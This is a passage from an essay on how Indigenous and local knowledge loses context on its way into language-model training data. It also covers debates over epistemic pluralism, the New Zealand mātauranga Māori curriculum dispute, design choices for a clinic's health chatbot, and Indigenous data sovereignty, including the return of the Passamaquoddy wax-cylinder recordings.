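Nadasdy thinks the biologists were capable of understanding the argument. Some had worked with First Nation people for years, and other scientists already study elephants and primates as social animals. But the biologists had to justify their advice with scientific evidence, and the outfitters, who had friends in government, would have attacked any advice that lacked it. The elders may also have been wrong about the rams. Nobody tested their claim, although the biologists could have compared the survival of young rams in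 areas with many old rams and areas with few.

Even testimony about numbers had little effect. Kluane members said the herds had been shrinking since the 1960s, before the first aerial survey in 1974. The committee set the recovery target at 1,314 sheep, the count from 1980, because that was the highest any aerial survey had recorded. The First Nation accepted this figure only because the biologists would not agree to a higher one.

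The biologists did accept local knowledge on one occasion. In July 1996 they counted 147 fewer sheep than the year before, a fall of almost 26 per cent. An outfitter's eight guides then found about 100 sheep in an area where the helicopter crew had seen none, and the biologists concluded that their survey was at fault. Nadasdy finds it telling that the only real success involved an outfitter and no First Nation people. Power probably played a part, but the biologists could also check the guides' figures, which were collected within months of the survey and matched it closely elsewhere, whereas they had no way to check a memory of the 1960s.

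Other committees have done better. *Integration or co-optation?* studied the Alaska Beluga Whale Committee, where Native hunters helped suggest hypotheses, collect samples and interpret data. It found several signs of success, which it credited to a membership structure that gave hunters real power and to many chances for hunters and scientists to talk informally. The hunters still often saw science as a tool of state control.

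The Yukon case may discourage dataset builders, because better recordings of the elders would not have changed the decision about the rams. The committee had heard the argument in person, and the biologists understood it.

### From the hillside to a language model

The old woman's knowledge passes through several people and programs before it reaches a language model, even though no committee is involved. A student records her on the hillside for twenty minutes and then types out what she said. The *transcript* doesn't show how she handled the stems or which ridge she was pointing at when she said "over there". The student may also tidy up her speech. In *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation*, a survey of language technology in the Indian subcontinent, Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) explain that everyday speech there often differs greatly from the formal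 language, which supplies most training data. Even the word for money varies within Kannada, from *duddu* in Bengaluru to *rokka* in Dharwad. If only these villages have a word for grass that is dry on top and damp below, a student who replaces it with the standard word for "dry" removes the most important part of her instruction.

The student then *translates* the transcript into English. Suppose our language, like Tamil, has two words for "we", one that includes the listener and one that does not. The old woman uses the second when she says "We burn this hillside", so every speaker of the language understands that the visitor may not burn it, but an English reader can't tell. Madva and colleagues give examples in the other direction. A Hindi speaker who says "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend" has to choose a verb form that shows the speaker's gender, which the English sentence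 leaves open. "I own this house" becomes "This house is mine" in Hindi and Kannada, and they see a difference of worldview in this. That seems too much to conclude from one sentence, since English speakers also say "This house is mine".

*Deduplication* removes nearly identical texts, which helps to prevent memorisation. But suppose forty families give the student almost identical accounts of the burning. They have watched each other's fires for generations, and their agreement is part of their evidence. If a program deletes thirty-nine of the accounts, the remaining account looks like one person's opinion.

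The program can also delete the differences. A common method splits each text into overlapping runs of five words, then divides the number of runs that two texts share by the total number of distinct runs in the two. Two accounts of 200 words might differ in only three, well apart from each other: the name of the hillside, the tree whose flowers must have fallen, and the direction of the wind. Each account has 196 runs, and each changed word alters five of them, so the accounts share 181 of 211 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.86. If the developer counts anything above 0.8 as a duplicate, the program deletes one account, including the three words from which the second family knew where and when to burn.

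*Tokenisation* cuts the surviving text into the small pieces that a model works with. A program can rejoin the pieces, so no text is lost, but bad cuts make the language harder to learn. In Kannada, for example, *mane* (house) and *inda* (from) combine into *maneyinda*, with an extra sound at the join, so a program can't find the boundary just by looking for the two words. Madva and colleagues cite a tokeniser for such languages that improved when its makers built in the joining rules. Developers usually derive the pieces from whatever text they have most of, so a tokeniser might keep the English word "grass" whole but split the villagers' word for half-dry grass into six fragments.

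When *training* begins, the account is a few hundred pieces among trillions. The model learns about grass fires mostly from other texts, such as newspaper reports and advice from fire services in California or Australia. A young villager who asks a chatbot when to burn may therefore get Californian advice. If the old woman's account does influence the model, a farmer in Portugal can get a version of her rule without the tree, the stems or the neighbours.

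Metadata, the information stored alongside a text about where it came from, could prevent some of these losses.

| Step | Metadata that would help | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Speaker, place, date, dialect and a link to the recording | The feel of the damp stems |
| Translation | The original sentence, with a note on "we" | What a native speaker hears without needing a note |
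| Deduplication | How many families gave the account and where they differed | Each family's own way of telling it |
| Tokenisation | Marked boundaries between the parts of words | Very little, since a program can restore the text |
| Training | Place and conditions written into the text itself | Any guarantee that the model will repeat them |

The last row matters most, because developers usually train on the text alone and drop any separate fields. A line at the top of the account, such as "This applies only to the eastern hillside", at least gives the model a chance to connect the account to that place. If the student records the third verse of the song and labels it "initiated adults only", a crawler can still copy the words and ignore the label. The safe course is to switch off the recorder after the second verse, unless the initiates decide otherwise.

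Someone also has to choose the metadata categories. An "author" field can record the old woman but perhaps not the family that holds the right to burn. Corn and Patrick quote the Indigenous Australian educationalist Martin Nakata, who warns about documenting knowledge in ways that separate it from "the people who are its agents" and spread it across Western systems of classification.

### Systems that try to lose less

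Verran and her colleagues designed TAMI (Texts, Audio, Movies, Images), a small database with no built-in categories, so that the families using it could arrange their files as they liked. The project began in 2003 and brought programmers together with Aboriginal teachers, parents and grandparents in northern Australia who wanted to teach children about their places. A computer's division into word files and image files does not correspond to the families' own categories, which include *gurrutu* (kin) and *djalkiri* (footsteps of the ancestors).

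Verran reports that many people, Indigenous and not, were horrified by the idea of digitising such knowledge. They feared that it would push aside the elders who had authority over it and teach children representations of a place instead of how to live there. She answers that making a digital collection often takes children to places they would not otherwise have visited, with older people who can tell them the stories. These trips may do more good than the files they produce.

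Verran also suggests that moving between computer categories and Aboriginal ones could sharpen children's thinking. Her evidence is a study in Nigeria and Australia some twenty years earlier, in which she asked about 250 children questions such as whether the amount of water changes when someone pours it into two glasses. Children who spoke both Yoruba and English did better than village children who spoke only Yoruba, and better than English-speaking Australians of the same age. But the bilingual children came from a privileged group and attended a university's school, which may explain part of their lead. The study also did not involve computers or learning about places. In 2006 TAMI existed "only as a proof of concept", so Verran was describing what it might do.

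Djalkiri Wäŋa, the Milingimbi database, is in use. The organisation behind it has brought back over 25,000 photographs of people, places, artworks and objects, along with their data, from some 80 locations around the world. Senior Yolngu people decide what everyone may see and oversee the correction of records and spelling. At one minute each, 25,000 photographs would take them more than 400 hours. That is feasible for one community's heritage, but nobody could check a web crawl this way.

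*IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that finds references to Indigenous knowledge in research publications. The system takes the opposite approach to TAMI by starting with a fixed set of categories, though Inuit partners helped to choose them. The nine categories, which include food systems, governance, and land and environment, came out of a workshop on muskoxen in Cambridge Bay, in the Canadian Arctic, in January 2024. The researchers ran the system on 417 documents, about 31,000 pages in all. One of its three methods picked out more than 100,000 names and terms. An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities reviewed a fifth of them and accepted 94.87 per cent of those.

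That is a good result for labelling terms, but it does not measure how much knowledge survived. The documents are academic papers and government reports, so IKTRACE never had access to anything their authors left out. The researchers kept the file name and page numbers for each passage so readers can trace it to its source. But they removed tables, figures and acknowledgments because these might cause the program to make errors. That step would remove a map of burning grounds, or a line thanking an elder for a new word, although the Inuit partners had asked for this kind of credit. Azin and colleagues plan further checks by experts and communities before a chatbot uses the material.

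For India, Madva and colleagues propose "Culture Sensing", which would draw on local communities' knowledge in several forms, not only written text, and represent their worldviews in AI models. They hope to preserve little-known knowledge systems that are close to disappearing, and illustrate the idea with two uses of AI to analyse such systems. Culture Sensing itself is a research direction. Its value for the old woman would depend on whether a model could keep her account connected to her hillside, which would need to be tested.

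In the most ambitious proposal, *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) present an Indigenous-led research programme that aims to design AI on the basis of Indigenous knowledge. They object to a well-known definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that this definition makes intelligence the property of a single agent and neglects the relationships that existed before the agent arrived. One of the programme's three strands builds ties between disciplines and communities, another imagines what Indigenous AI could be, and the third explores prototypes that apply Indigenous perspectives to technical problems.

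Lewis and colleagues blame many of AI's failings partly on "Western rationalist epistemologies". Agrawal's objection applies to this phrase, since Western thinkers disagree widely with each other. Lewis and colleagues argue more convincingly against specific assumptions in computing, such as the idea that the user is an individual or that text can be separated from context. The old woman's case contradicts both. A relational system might ask who lives downwind before giving any advice about fire. Researchers could test for that behaviour, and they should compare the system with an ordinary chatbot told to ask the same question.

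### Books strip context too

A written account of a practice can be useful even though it loses most of the context. People learn to bake from cookery books, which can't convey how dough should feel. Agrawal's argument supports this point. If nothing makes sense without a context, then someone who uses the burning method elsewhere has given it a new one, which may work perfectly well. A written account could also benefit the village. If the government banned burning for thirty years and the old woman died in the meantime, her grandchildren would be glad of even a bad transcript, because they would still know which hillside she meant.

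Turning knowledge into data is not always harmful, and a community may reasonably decide that a partial record is better than none. But a language model may leave out context that a book tends to keep. A book on grass fires has an author and usually makes clear which region it covers, so readers elsewhere have some warning that it may not apply to them. A model blends the account with thousands of others and may answer without naming any of them.

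In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that a written text gives the same answer whatever you ask it. A chatbot can answer the next question, but models asked about Igbo customs often made their answers up. If a farmer wants to know which tree has to drop its flowers first and a book doesn't mention it, the farmer has to find someone who knows, whereas a chatbot may name a tree that doesn't grow there.

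Developers can keep some of the advantages of a book by storing the account separately and having the chatbot look it up and quote it. The farmer would then see the old woman's words, the name of the hillside and the date of the recording. The chatbot could still quote the wrong passage, but the farmer could notice that it was about a different hillside.

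## Whether different ways of knowing can all be right

The farmer who looks up the old woman's account may find that her signs point to Tuesday, while a fire service, going by temperature and humidity, recommends Friday. The farmer has to pick a day, and being told that both ways of knowing deserve respect doesn't help with that choice.

Decolonial writers often defend epistemic pluralism, the view that there is more than one legitimate way of knowing. People use the term for at least three claims, and only one implies that two contradictory answers to the same question can both be right.

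### Many methods, many questions and relativism

The most modest claim is that people can reach the truth by several methods. In two fishing villages in Bahia, Brazil, people know that a hawk called the *gacici* calls when the tide turns, and they use the call to judge when to collect their catch. Ludwig and El-Hani (2020) explain in *Philosophy of Ethnobiology* that zoologists have published almost nothing on the bird's biology. The villagers learned when the hawk calls by watching, without help from zoologists.

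Pluralism can also mean that people ask different questions, so their answers differ without conflicting. The same villagers recognise two kinds of sandpiper, small and large, where zoologists recognise at least eleven species. Both counts are correct, because the villagers sort the birds by size and the zoologists sort them by species. A benchmark that accepts a single answer would mark one count wrong. As an example of an idea that doesn't translate, Santos's *Beyond abyssal thinking* cites Kwasi Wiredu's argument that "I think, therefore I am" cannot be put into Akan, where the nearest equivalent of "I am" means being in a place. Akan speakers who have no such sentence are not denying what Descartes wrote.

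Relativism is the much stronger claim that contradictory statements can be equally true, each for the people who hold it. Archaeologists hold that the ancestors of the Lakota, a people of the North American plains, crossed the Bering Strait from Asia. A Lakota account is that they came from inside the earth. If that account is about the people's bond with their land, the two do not conflict. But some Lakota may mean it literally, and it would be condescending to decide for them that they don't. Read literally, it contradicts the archaeologists' account, and only a relativist can call both true.

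Decolonial writers' arguments rarely depend on relativism. Quijano's complaint that Europeans treated their own outlook as universal reason requires only that other people have methods and questions worth taking seriously. Someone who objects that a pretraining filter removed accurate knowledge of plants relies on the ordinary idea of accuracy. When Amber Craig says that officials surveyed Māori land and took it, she means that this happened, whatever the officials believed.

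### Boghossian on equal validity

In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian argues against what he calls Equal Validity, the doctrine that there are many radically different but equally valid ways of knowing the world, of which science is just one.

One of Boghossian's arguments is against relativism about facts. A relativist might replace "There were dinosaurs" with "According to a theory we accept, there were dinosaurs." Boghossian asks whether the new sentence is simply true. If it is, some facts are absolute after all, namely facts about which theories people accept, and it would be strange to have those but no absolute facts about dinosaurs. If it isn't, the relativist must add another "according to a theory we accept" in front, then another, without end.

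Relativism about evidence is harder to dismiss. Galileo trusted what he saw through his telescope, while Cardinal Bellarmine gave great weight to the Bible's account of the heavens. If Bellarmine defends the Bible by quoting it, he argues in a circle. But Galileo relies on induction, which means expecting observed patterns to continue, and the obvious defence of induction, that it has worked so far, is itself inductive. So it can seem that neither man is entitled to call the other's standards wrong.

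Boghossian replies that we may rely on our basic principles without first proving them, unless we meet a rival set that is coherent, has an impressive record in the actual world and differs fundamentally from ours. He doubts that Cardinal Bellarmine had one, since Bellarmine used his eyes to read the Bible and induction to expect the same words there the next day. Boghossian also finds relativism about evidence incoherent, because a relativist who thinks that no principle of evidence is correct cannot sensibly advise people to keep following their own.

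Boghossian's political argument matters most here. He warns, in a passage MacFarlane quotes in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes*, that if the powerful can't criticise the oppressed because each side's standards belong to its own perspective, then the oppressed can't criticise the powerful either. A colonial official who recorded inhabited hillsides as empty land could answer his critics by saying that the hillsides were empty by his standards.

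### Three replies

MacFarlane thinks Boghossian dismisses Bellarmine too quickly. Principles of evidence give only provisional verdicts, which people have to weigh against each other, as they do when they suspect an optical illusion. Bellarmine could trust both his eyes and the Bible, and ask for stronger evidence whenever they conflicted, without contradicting himself. MacFarlane compares this to Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a probability and revise it as evidence arrives:

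odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a mother among our 50,000 speakers thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a bark tea lowers fever, because her family has long used it. A doctor new to the district puts the chance at 1 per cent. A study then produces a result with a likelihood ratio of 20. The mother's odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95 per cent. The doctor's rise from 1:99 to 20:99, or about 17 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, and in this sense Bellarmine can be as justified as Galileo, given what each believed at the start.

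That is a form of equal validity, but it concerns justification, not truth. The tea either lowers fever or it doesn't, whatever the two of them believe. After two more results of the same strength, the doctor's probability that the tea works is about 99 per cent. They come to agree because they accept the same likelihood ratio, whereas Galileo and Bellarmine might have disagreed about how much telescope observations prove.

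Santos, the sociologist who coined "epistemicide", objects to ranking ways of knowing once and for all. He argues that colonial thinkers divided knowledge in two. They let scientists, philosophers and theologians argue about what was true, but did not count what peasants and Indigenous people knew as even false, only as belief or as raw material for research. His alternative is an "ecology of knowledges", in which every kind of knowledge, including science, is incomplete, and people rank kinds of knowledge case by case, by what each makes possible. Santos grants that modern science has "an unquestionable superiority" in many areas of social life.

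His main example is Bali, where the priests of a water temple managed the irrigation of the rice fields. In the 1960s, promoters of the Green Revolution, a campaign to raise harvests with scientific farming, replaced the priests' system because they thought it was superstition. Santos reports that rice yields fell by more than half and that the old system had to be restored. Thirty years later, researchers with a computer model found that the priests' schedule was more efficient than the alternatives. (Santos writes that it beat any other "conceivable" system, but a model can only compare the schedules that somebody puts into it.)

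The Bali case is strong evidence that more than one method works, but it doesn't support relativism. Santos uses harvest figures and a computer model to show that the engineers were wrong, and they would have had to accept that evidence. When two kinds of knowledge could both do a job, he would choose the one that gives the people concerned the largest role in designing and controlling the work and the most benefit from it. That is a good rule for irrigation, but we can't use it to find out which medicine works. Aguirre-García argues in *Boaventura de Sousa Santos y Paul Feyerabend sobre la proliferación de alternativas* that Santos inherits weaknesses from Feyerabend, a philosopher who wanted rival theories to multiply, and that the ecology of knowledges needs a fuller theory of knowledge than Santos gives it.

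The American philosopher Sandra Harding wanted science to be more objective. She called for "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence and start from the lives of people with little power, who often notice what the powerful take for granted. Harding accepted that beliefs vary with history and society but denied that they are all equally good. A biologist in the Yukon who followed her advice would have studied whether the elders' claim about old rams was true. Of the three replies, Harding's is the most useful to decolonial writers, because it lets them criticise science as biased while still holding that beliefs can be right or wrong.

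### Who checks whose claims

If scientists have to test every traditional claim before anyone may act on it, they judge all other knowledge without being judged by anyone outside science, an imbalance that Ludwig and El-Hani object to. Agrawal observed that validation by scientific standards also keeps only the parts of a practice that the test can detect. But if nobody tests traditional claims, people will accept false ones, and they can die from a false claim about a medicine.

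Two ways of knowing can each reveal weaknesses in the other. Ludwig and El-Hani describe a dispute in Canada between government biologists and clam diggers of the Kwakwaka'wakw First Nation. The biologists estimated the number of clams by digging in randomly chosen plots with straight edges, while the diggers judged by their harvests. The biologists' plots did not fit against rock walls, where clams can be plentiful, so the diggers could tell them where the survey went wrong. But the harvests depended on each digger's style, whereas anyone could repeat the survey.

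How much testing a claim needs also depends on the claim. Zé, a fisherman in Bahia, told the researchers that once a net has caught fish, he trusts it, and if it later comes up empty, he concludes there were no fish. This is reasonable for nets, which don't catch fish unless they work, although Zé might be slow to notice a tear. The same rule would be dangerous for medicines, because most fevers pass without treatment. A healer who counts one recovery as proof, and blames every later failure on a stronger illness, could never discover that a remedy is useless. Doctors made this mistake for centuries with bloodletting.

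A claim that scientists haven't tested may still have been checked by someone else. In *Two-Eyed Seeing and other lessons learned within a co-learning journey* (Bartlett, Marshall and Marshall, 2012), Albert Marshall, an elder of the Mi'kmaw people of eastern Canada, warns that some people are tempted to "just make it up" when others ask for traditional knowledge. He wants recognised elders and knowledge holders to validate what anyone puts forward. Their validation can establish that a remedy is Mi'kmaw, but not by itself that the remedy works. A dataset of remedies would therefore need one label for whether a remedy is Mi'kmaw and another for whether it works, each with the name of whoever checked it.

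### Partial overlap and Two-Eyed Seeing

Ludwig and El-Hani picture two knowledge systems as overlapping circles, trying to avoid both absorbing traditional knowledge into science and treating it as entirely separate. People in both systems may agree on some of what exists, how to find things out and what is worth protecting, but each system also contains assumptions the other lacks. In Bahia, for example, villagers explain that a shellfish disappears from the estuary when heavy rain upstream brings in fresh water, which kills it. A biologist would recognise this as an ordinary causal explanation.

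Other beliefs lie outside the overlap. Villagers say the Caipora, a being from Tupi-Guarani mythology, makes people lose their way in the mangroves if they misbehave there, for instance by stripping too much bark from the red mangrove. A conservation scientist can support the limit on bark without believing in the Caipora. Ludwig and El-Hani warn that scientists who recognise only the parts that match their own views still decide alone what counts as knowledge. To the villagers, the limit belongs to a moral order of people, mangroves and beings such as the Caipora, so a manager who writes it down as a quota changes its meaning.

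They acknowledge that their model does not resolve conflicts outside the overlap. They suggest starting from self-determination, with communities deciding when outside knowledge is relevant to their own concerns. But it is often unclear who should decide. People who live in a forest have a claim to decide, and so perhaps does everyone whose climate depends on it. CORDIS's *Harnessing the power of indigenous knowledge*, an article on Ludwig's later work, describes integrating the two kinds of knowledge as difficult and sometimes impossible.

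Albert Marshall proposed Two-Eyed Seeing in 2004. It means learning to see with the strengths of Indigenous knowledge from one eye and the strengths of Western knowledge from the other, and using both eyes together for everyone's benefit. Iwama, Marshall and colleagues stress in *Two-Eyed Seeing and the Language of Healing* that it does not merge the two systems. People move back and forth between them, since one may be more useful today and the other tomorrow.

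Murdena Marshall, also a Mi'kmaw elder, draws four concentric circles around a medicinal plant to show how far the sharing can go. The outermost is physical knowledge of the medicine, which scientists and elders can easily share. The next two are personal connection to the medicine and then respect for it, which scientists leave out of their methods, although a keen naturalist may feel both. The innermost is the medicine's sacred nature, which she says people can truly understand only in the local Indigenous language. If she is right, an English dataset of any size could at best cover what is in the outer circles.

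The approach had some success in teaching. Bartlett and the Marshalls helped create a science degree at Cape Breton University that taught both kinds of knowledge side by side. Twenty-seven Mi'kmaw students with some connection to the programme graduated in science or a related subject, compared with fewer than five who had no connection to it. No students have enrolled since 2007, which Bartlett and colleagues blame largely on university politics. The graduation figures suggest that the courses attracted students who would otherwise have stayed away from science, but they don't show what to do when the two kinds of knowledge conflict. Marshall advises judging which knowledge is stronger in the circumstances, but a healer and a doctor who disagree about a medicine may well also disagree about whose knowledge is stronger.

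### The letter to the *Listener*

In 2021 a New Zealand government working group proposed changes to the Māori school curriculum to give *mātauranga Māori* (Māori knowledge and ways of knowing) parity with the other bodies of knowledge in the national school qualification. In one new course, students would discuss the notion that science is a Western European invention and how people had used science to justify colonisation.

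Seven professors at the University of Auckland objected in a letter to the weekly *New Zealand Listener*, *In defence of science* (Clements, Cooper and colleagues, 2021). They argued that science is universal, with roots in Egypt, Mesopotamia, Greece, India and the medieval Islamic world, and that people had used it to aid colonisation, as they had used art and literature. They accepted that Indigenous knowledge is critical for preserving culture and local practices and plays key roles in policy, but held that it "falls far short" of science in discovering "empirical, universal truths". Treating it as equivalent to science, they argued, would patronise Indigenous people and fail them.

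The university's vice-chancellor said the letter did not represent the university's views, according to RNZ's *University academics' claim mātauranga Māori 'not science' sparks controversy* (2021). Royal Society Te Apārangi, the national academy, rejected what it called the professors' "narrow and outmoded definition of science". Three of the professors were Fellows of the academy. In *In defence of mātauranga Māori*, the president of the New Zealand Psychological Society accused the professors of using racist tropes, inviting moral panic and having no research to support their conclusion. PESA Agora's *Defending science from what?* (2021) questioned their claim to be defending science.

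The professors stood by the letter. New Zealand Geographic's *University academics’ claim mātauranga Māori ‘not science’ sparks controversy* reports their reply that writers on mātauranga Māori do not agree on what it is. The Royal Society had alleged that the professors denied mātauranga was a "valid truth", but an opinion piece in the NZ Herald pointed out that they never had. In its *He Pānui Statement* (2022), Royal Society Te Apārangi eventually conceded that the letter contained no such denial and no definition of science, and expressed regret that many people thought the society had shut down debate. It also reaffirmed the standing of all its Fellows and the value of mātauranga Māori. The society had handled two complaints that other people brought against the Fellows.

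Much of the quarrel was about the words "parity" and "science". A school can give history and physics equal credit without claiming that history is physics, so the working group could have had parity even if mātauranga is not science. The professors had reason to resist the idea that science belongs to Europe, although a class can discuss that idea without teaching it as fact. But "empirical, universal truths" is a poor test of what Indigenous knowledge can discover. The observation that a hawk calls when the tide turns in one Brazilian estuary is empirical and true, and it doesn't need to be universal, since plenty of published ecology is just as local.

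New Zealanders are still arguing about the curriculum, though now less about definitions. The government released a new science curriculum for younger pupils in August 2026, after receiving about 3,900 submissions on the draft (New Zealand Government, *Updated science and social sciences curriculum prepares students for a changing world*, 2026). The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates alleged breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown, then found breaches in the national curriculum. *CURRICULUM TRUST CRISIS* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that the body representing Māori-language schools responded by calling for genuinely shared decisions. *What happened to the uniquely Indigenous Māori curriculum?* (Moss, 2026) quotes the tribunal's view that the government's approach was "more like an experiment grounded in ideology" than one based on evidence of what would close the gap in Māori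 pupils' results. Both sides appeal to evidence, and neither side's case depends on relativism.

### A health assistant and the bark tea

Suppose our clinic's telephone line now has a chatbot. The mother calls at night and asks whether to give the bark tea to her six-year-old, who has had a fever for two days. The chatbot could judge the remedy, report what different people say about it or refer the mother to someone. Each design needs different training data and a different scoring rule.

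| What the chatbot does | Training data | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicates | Clinical trials, poisoning records and treatment guidelines, with a label for untested remedies | Share of verdicts that match the evidence, with a heavy penalty for calling a harmful remedy safe |
| Attributes | Statements by healers and nurses, with name, place, date and permission | Share of claims that the named person really made |
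| Refers | An up-to-date list of nurses and healers, and past calls with their outcomes | Penalties for urgent callers it fails to refer and for needless journeys |

An adjudicating chatbot gives the clearest answer, but its accuracy depends on its answer key. Of 100 local remedies, perhaps 10 have passed a trial, 10 have failed one and 80 have never been tested. If the key allows only "works" and "doesn't work", whoever writes it will probably put the 80 under "doesn't work", and a chatbot that repeats those labels will score 100 per cent. If the key includes an "untested" label, the chatbot has to tell most callers that nobody knows, which is honest but of little help to someone calling at night. The chatbot may also confuse remedies, for example by applying the result of a trial of a purified extract to a tea that every family brews at a different strength.

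A chatbot that attributes claims to their sources might answer that healers in the eastern villages give the tea for fever, while the clinic's nurses advise against it for young children. This answer counts as correct if it reports both views accurately, even if the tea is poisonous. The mother has to weigh the two views herself, and they will sound equally well founded even if one is based on 300 patients and the other on a guess. The chatbot could also make up a healer's opinion, or repeat a recipe that the healers never agreed to release.

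A chatbot that refers callers avoids judging the tea, but it still has to decide whether the mother needs a nurse or a healer, and how soon. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 callers need a nurse the same day, and that a missed emergency counts as much as 20 needless journeys. A chatbot that sends everyone to the nurse causes 950 needless journeys, for a penalty of 950. One that misses 5 emergencies and sends 100 people needlessly has a penalty of 5 × 20 + 100 = 200. If a missed emergency counts as much as 200 journeys, the second chatbot's penalty rises to 1,100, and sending everyone becomes the better policy. No trial can determine whether 20 or 200 is right. A family that lives six hours' walk from the clinic may choose a different figure than the clinic's manager would, and referral is useless to anyone if the road is flooded.

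The clinic would do best to combine the three. The chatbot should first ask about danger signs, such as a child who is hard to wake, and send those callers to a nurse at once. It should then judge whether the tea is safe, because a poisonous tea can harm anyone who drinks it. Murdena Marshall drew her circles for teaching people, but they also suggest how to divide the rest. Evidence about the plant's physical effects belongs to the outer circle, where healers and scientists can check each other. The chatbot can report how families say they use the tea, attributing this to them, and it should leave the sacred part to a healer who speaks the language.

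If good trials found that the tea is harmless but does not lower fever, the chatbot should tell the mother so. If the healers disagree, it should tell her that too. She may still want to give her daughter the tea because her own mother did, and the trials wouldn't count against that reason. But she would know not to wait for the tea to work before taking her daughter to the clinic.

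## Who has authority over a community's data

The clinic's chatbot should repeat the healers' recipe for bark tea only if someone with the right to release it has agreed. That right might belong to the healer who explained the recipe, her family, all the healers together or the speakers' association, and they may disagree.

Campaigners for Indigenous data sovereignty want the people the knowledge comes from to have authority over the data, not whoever holds the file. Kukutai and Taylor, in *Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (2016), argue that Indigenous peoples have "inherent and inalienable rights" over the collection, ownership and use of data about them, their ways of life and their territories. "Inherent" means the rights don't depend on a government granting them. The data include statistics, but also songs, family trees and measurements of a river. Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (2024), in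 *Indigenous Data Sovereignty*, describe the idea as a renewal of much older duties to care for communal knowledge and pass it on. They note that not everyone who does this work calls it Indigenous data sovereignty.

### Privacy, copyright and the nation-state

Privacy law mainly protects individuals. Kukutai (2024), in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*, points out that technology companies can draw conclusions about whole groups, and that Indigenous data sovereignty is largely about group rights. A Māori woman who uploads her family tree to a genealogy website may be happy to share it, but it is also her cousins' family tree, and many Māori consider genealogies sacred.

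The 2018 New Zealand census missed 16 per cent of the population and nearly a third of Māori, so the statistics office added people from other government records. Without those records, planners would have had a very poor count of Māori. But even if officials followed every privacy rule for each person they added, the tribes would still have no say in how the state counted them or used the results.

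Copyright usually belongs to whoever made a recording or wrote a text, and it eventually expires. A song that people have sung for two hundred years has no living author, so copyright gives the singers little protection. A visitor who records them, however, may get rights in the recording.

National data sovereignty is about which country's rules apply to data. The Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), quotes a definition of data sovereignty as managing information under the laws, practices and customs of the nation-state where it is located. A government could meet that definition by keeping Māori health records on a server in Auckland, even if no Māori organisation could see them.

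The main international text on Indigenous rights over knowledge is Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. It recognises Indigenous peoples' right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, including medicines and oral traditions, and their intellectual property over them. It doesn't require a known author or set an expiry date, so the bark tea and the burning song would both qualify. But the declaration is not a treaty, so a community can't sue a company for breaching Article 31 unless national law allows it.

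### OCAP, CARE and FAIR

First Nations in Canada drew up the OCAP principles in 1998, in connection with a health survey. The letters stand for ownership (a community collectively owns information about it), control (it decides how researchers collect and use the information), access (its members can obtain the information wherever it is kept) and possession (it physically holds the information). Possession often determines whether a community can exercise the other three. If a university keeps the only copy of recordings of a community's speakers, the community may formally own the recordings but still have to ask the university for them.

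Scientists who share data often follow the FAIR principles, published in 2016, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. FAIR doesn't require open access, so data behind a login can qualify. But our recordings could be fully FAIR, with a permanent identifier, a standard file format and a clear licence, even if the speakers had never heard of the dataset.

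The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) in 2019 to cover what FAIR leaves out. The alliance intended people to use CARE and FAIR together, and usually they can. An audio file in an unreadable format, for example, helps nobody. But the two sets of principles conflict over reuse. FAIR is partly meant to let strangers use data for purposes nobody had thought of when the data was collected, and speakers can't have authority over a new purpose unless someone comes back and asks them.

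### The Passamaquoddy cylinders

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes went to Calais, Maine, to test the wax-cylinder phonograph before an expedition to the American Southwest. Over three days he recorded songs, stories and words from members of the Passamaquoddy tribe on 36 cylinders, each holding two or three minutes. The Library of Congress' *Ancestral Voices* describes the 31 that remain as the oldest ethnographic field recordings known to survive.

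The cylinders went to Harvard's Peabody Museum, which gave them to the Library of Congress in the 1970s. According to the Maine Secretary of State, the Passamaquoddy did not learn about them until the 1980s, when they found that some sacred material, including a funeral ceremony, had been open to the public for years. The library sent them tape copies, but the sound was so poor that people could identify and translate only four cylinders.

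Copyright did not help the tribe. Anderson explains in *From Creative Commons to Local Contexts* that American law in 1890 treated the recordings as Fewkes's property, and that copyright in them now lasts until 2067. The singers have no share in the copyright because they did not operate the machine. In 2010 Anderson and a colleague, Kim Christen, started to write licences for such material, inspired by Creative Commons, the standard licences that authors use to let others reuse their work. But only a copyright holder can license a work, and the holders were nearly always the researchers, missionaries and officials who had done the recording, or the institutions that kept the results. Where copyright had expired, nobody could license the material.

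They designed Traditional Knowledge (TK) Labels instead. A label is a digital tag that a community adapts to its own rules and an archive displays beside an item. The Passamaquoddy Tribe chose three. *Elihtasik* ("how it is done") means users should credit the right people. *Ekehkimkewey* ("educational") marks material that people may share for teaching. *Ma yut monuwasiw* ("this is not sold") means users should not use the material commercially. The tribe considers itself the authority over the recordings "regardless of who is considered the 'legal owners'".

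The labels were part of a larger effort to return the recordings to the tribe. Anderson and Christen (2019), in *Decolonizing Attribution*, recall playing cleaner copies to elders and preschool children in Calais in May 2016. An elder, Gracie Davis, sang along to one song because her sister had taught it to her. The visitors left the files with the tribe on hard drives, and the children in the tribe's language class were soon learning the song. Later, elders picked out the voice of a third singer whom the catalogue didn't mention. Fewkes's field notes gave his name, "Pere Lacoute", in a single line. He was the great-uncle of one of the women translating the songs, and she had never heard his voice. The library added his name to its catalogue in June 2018.

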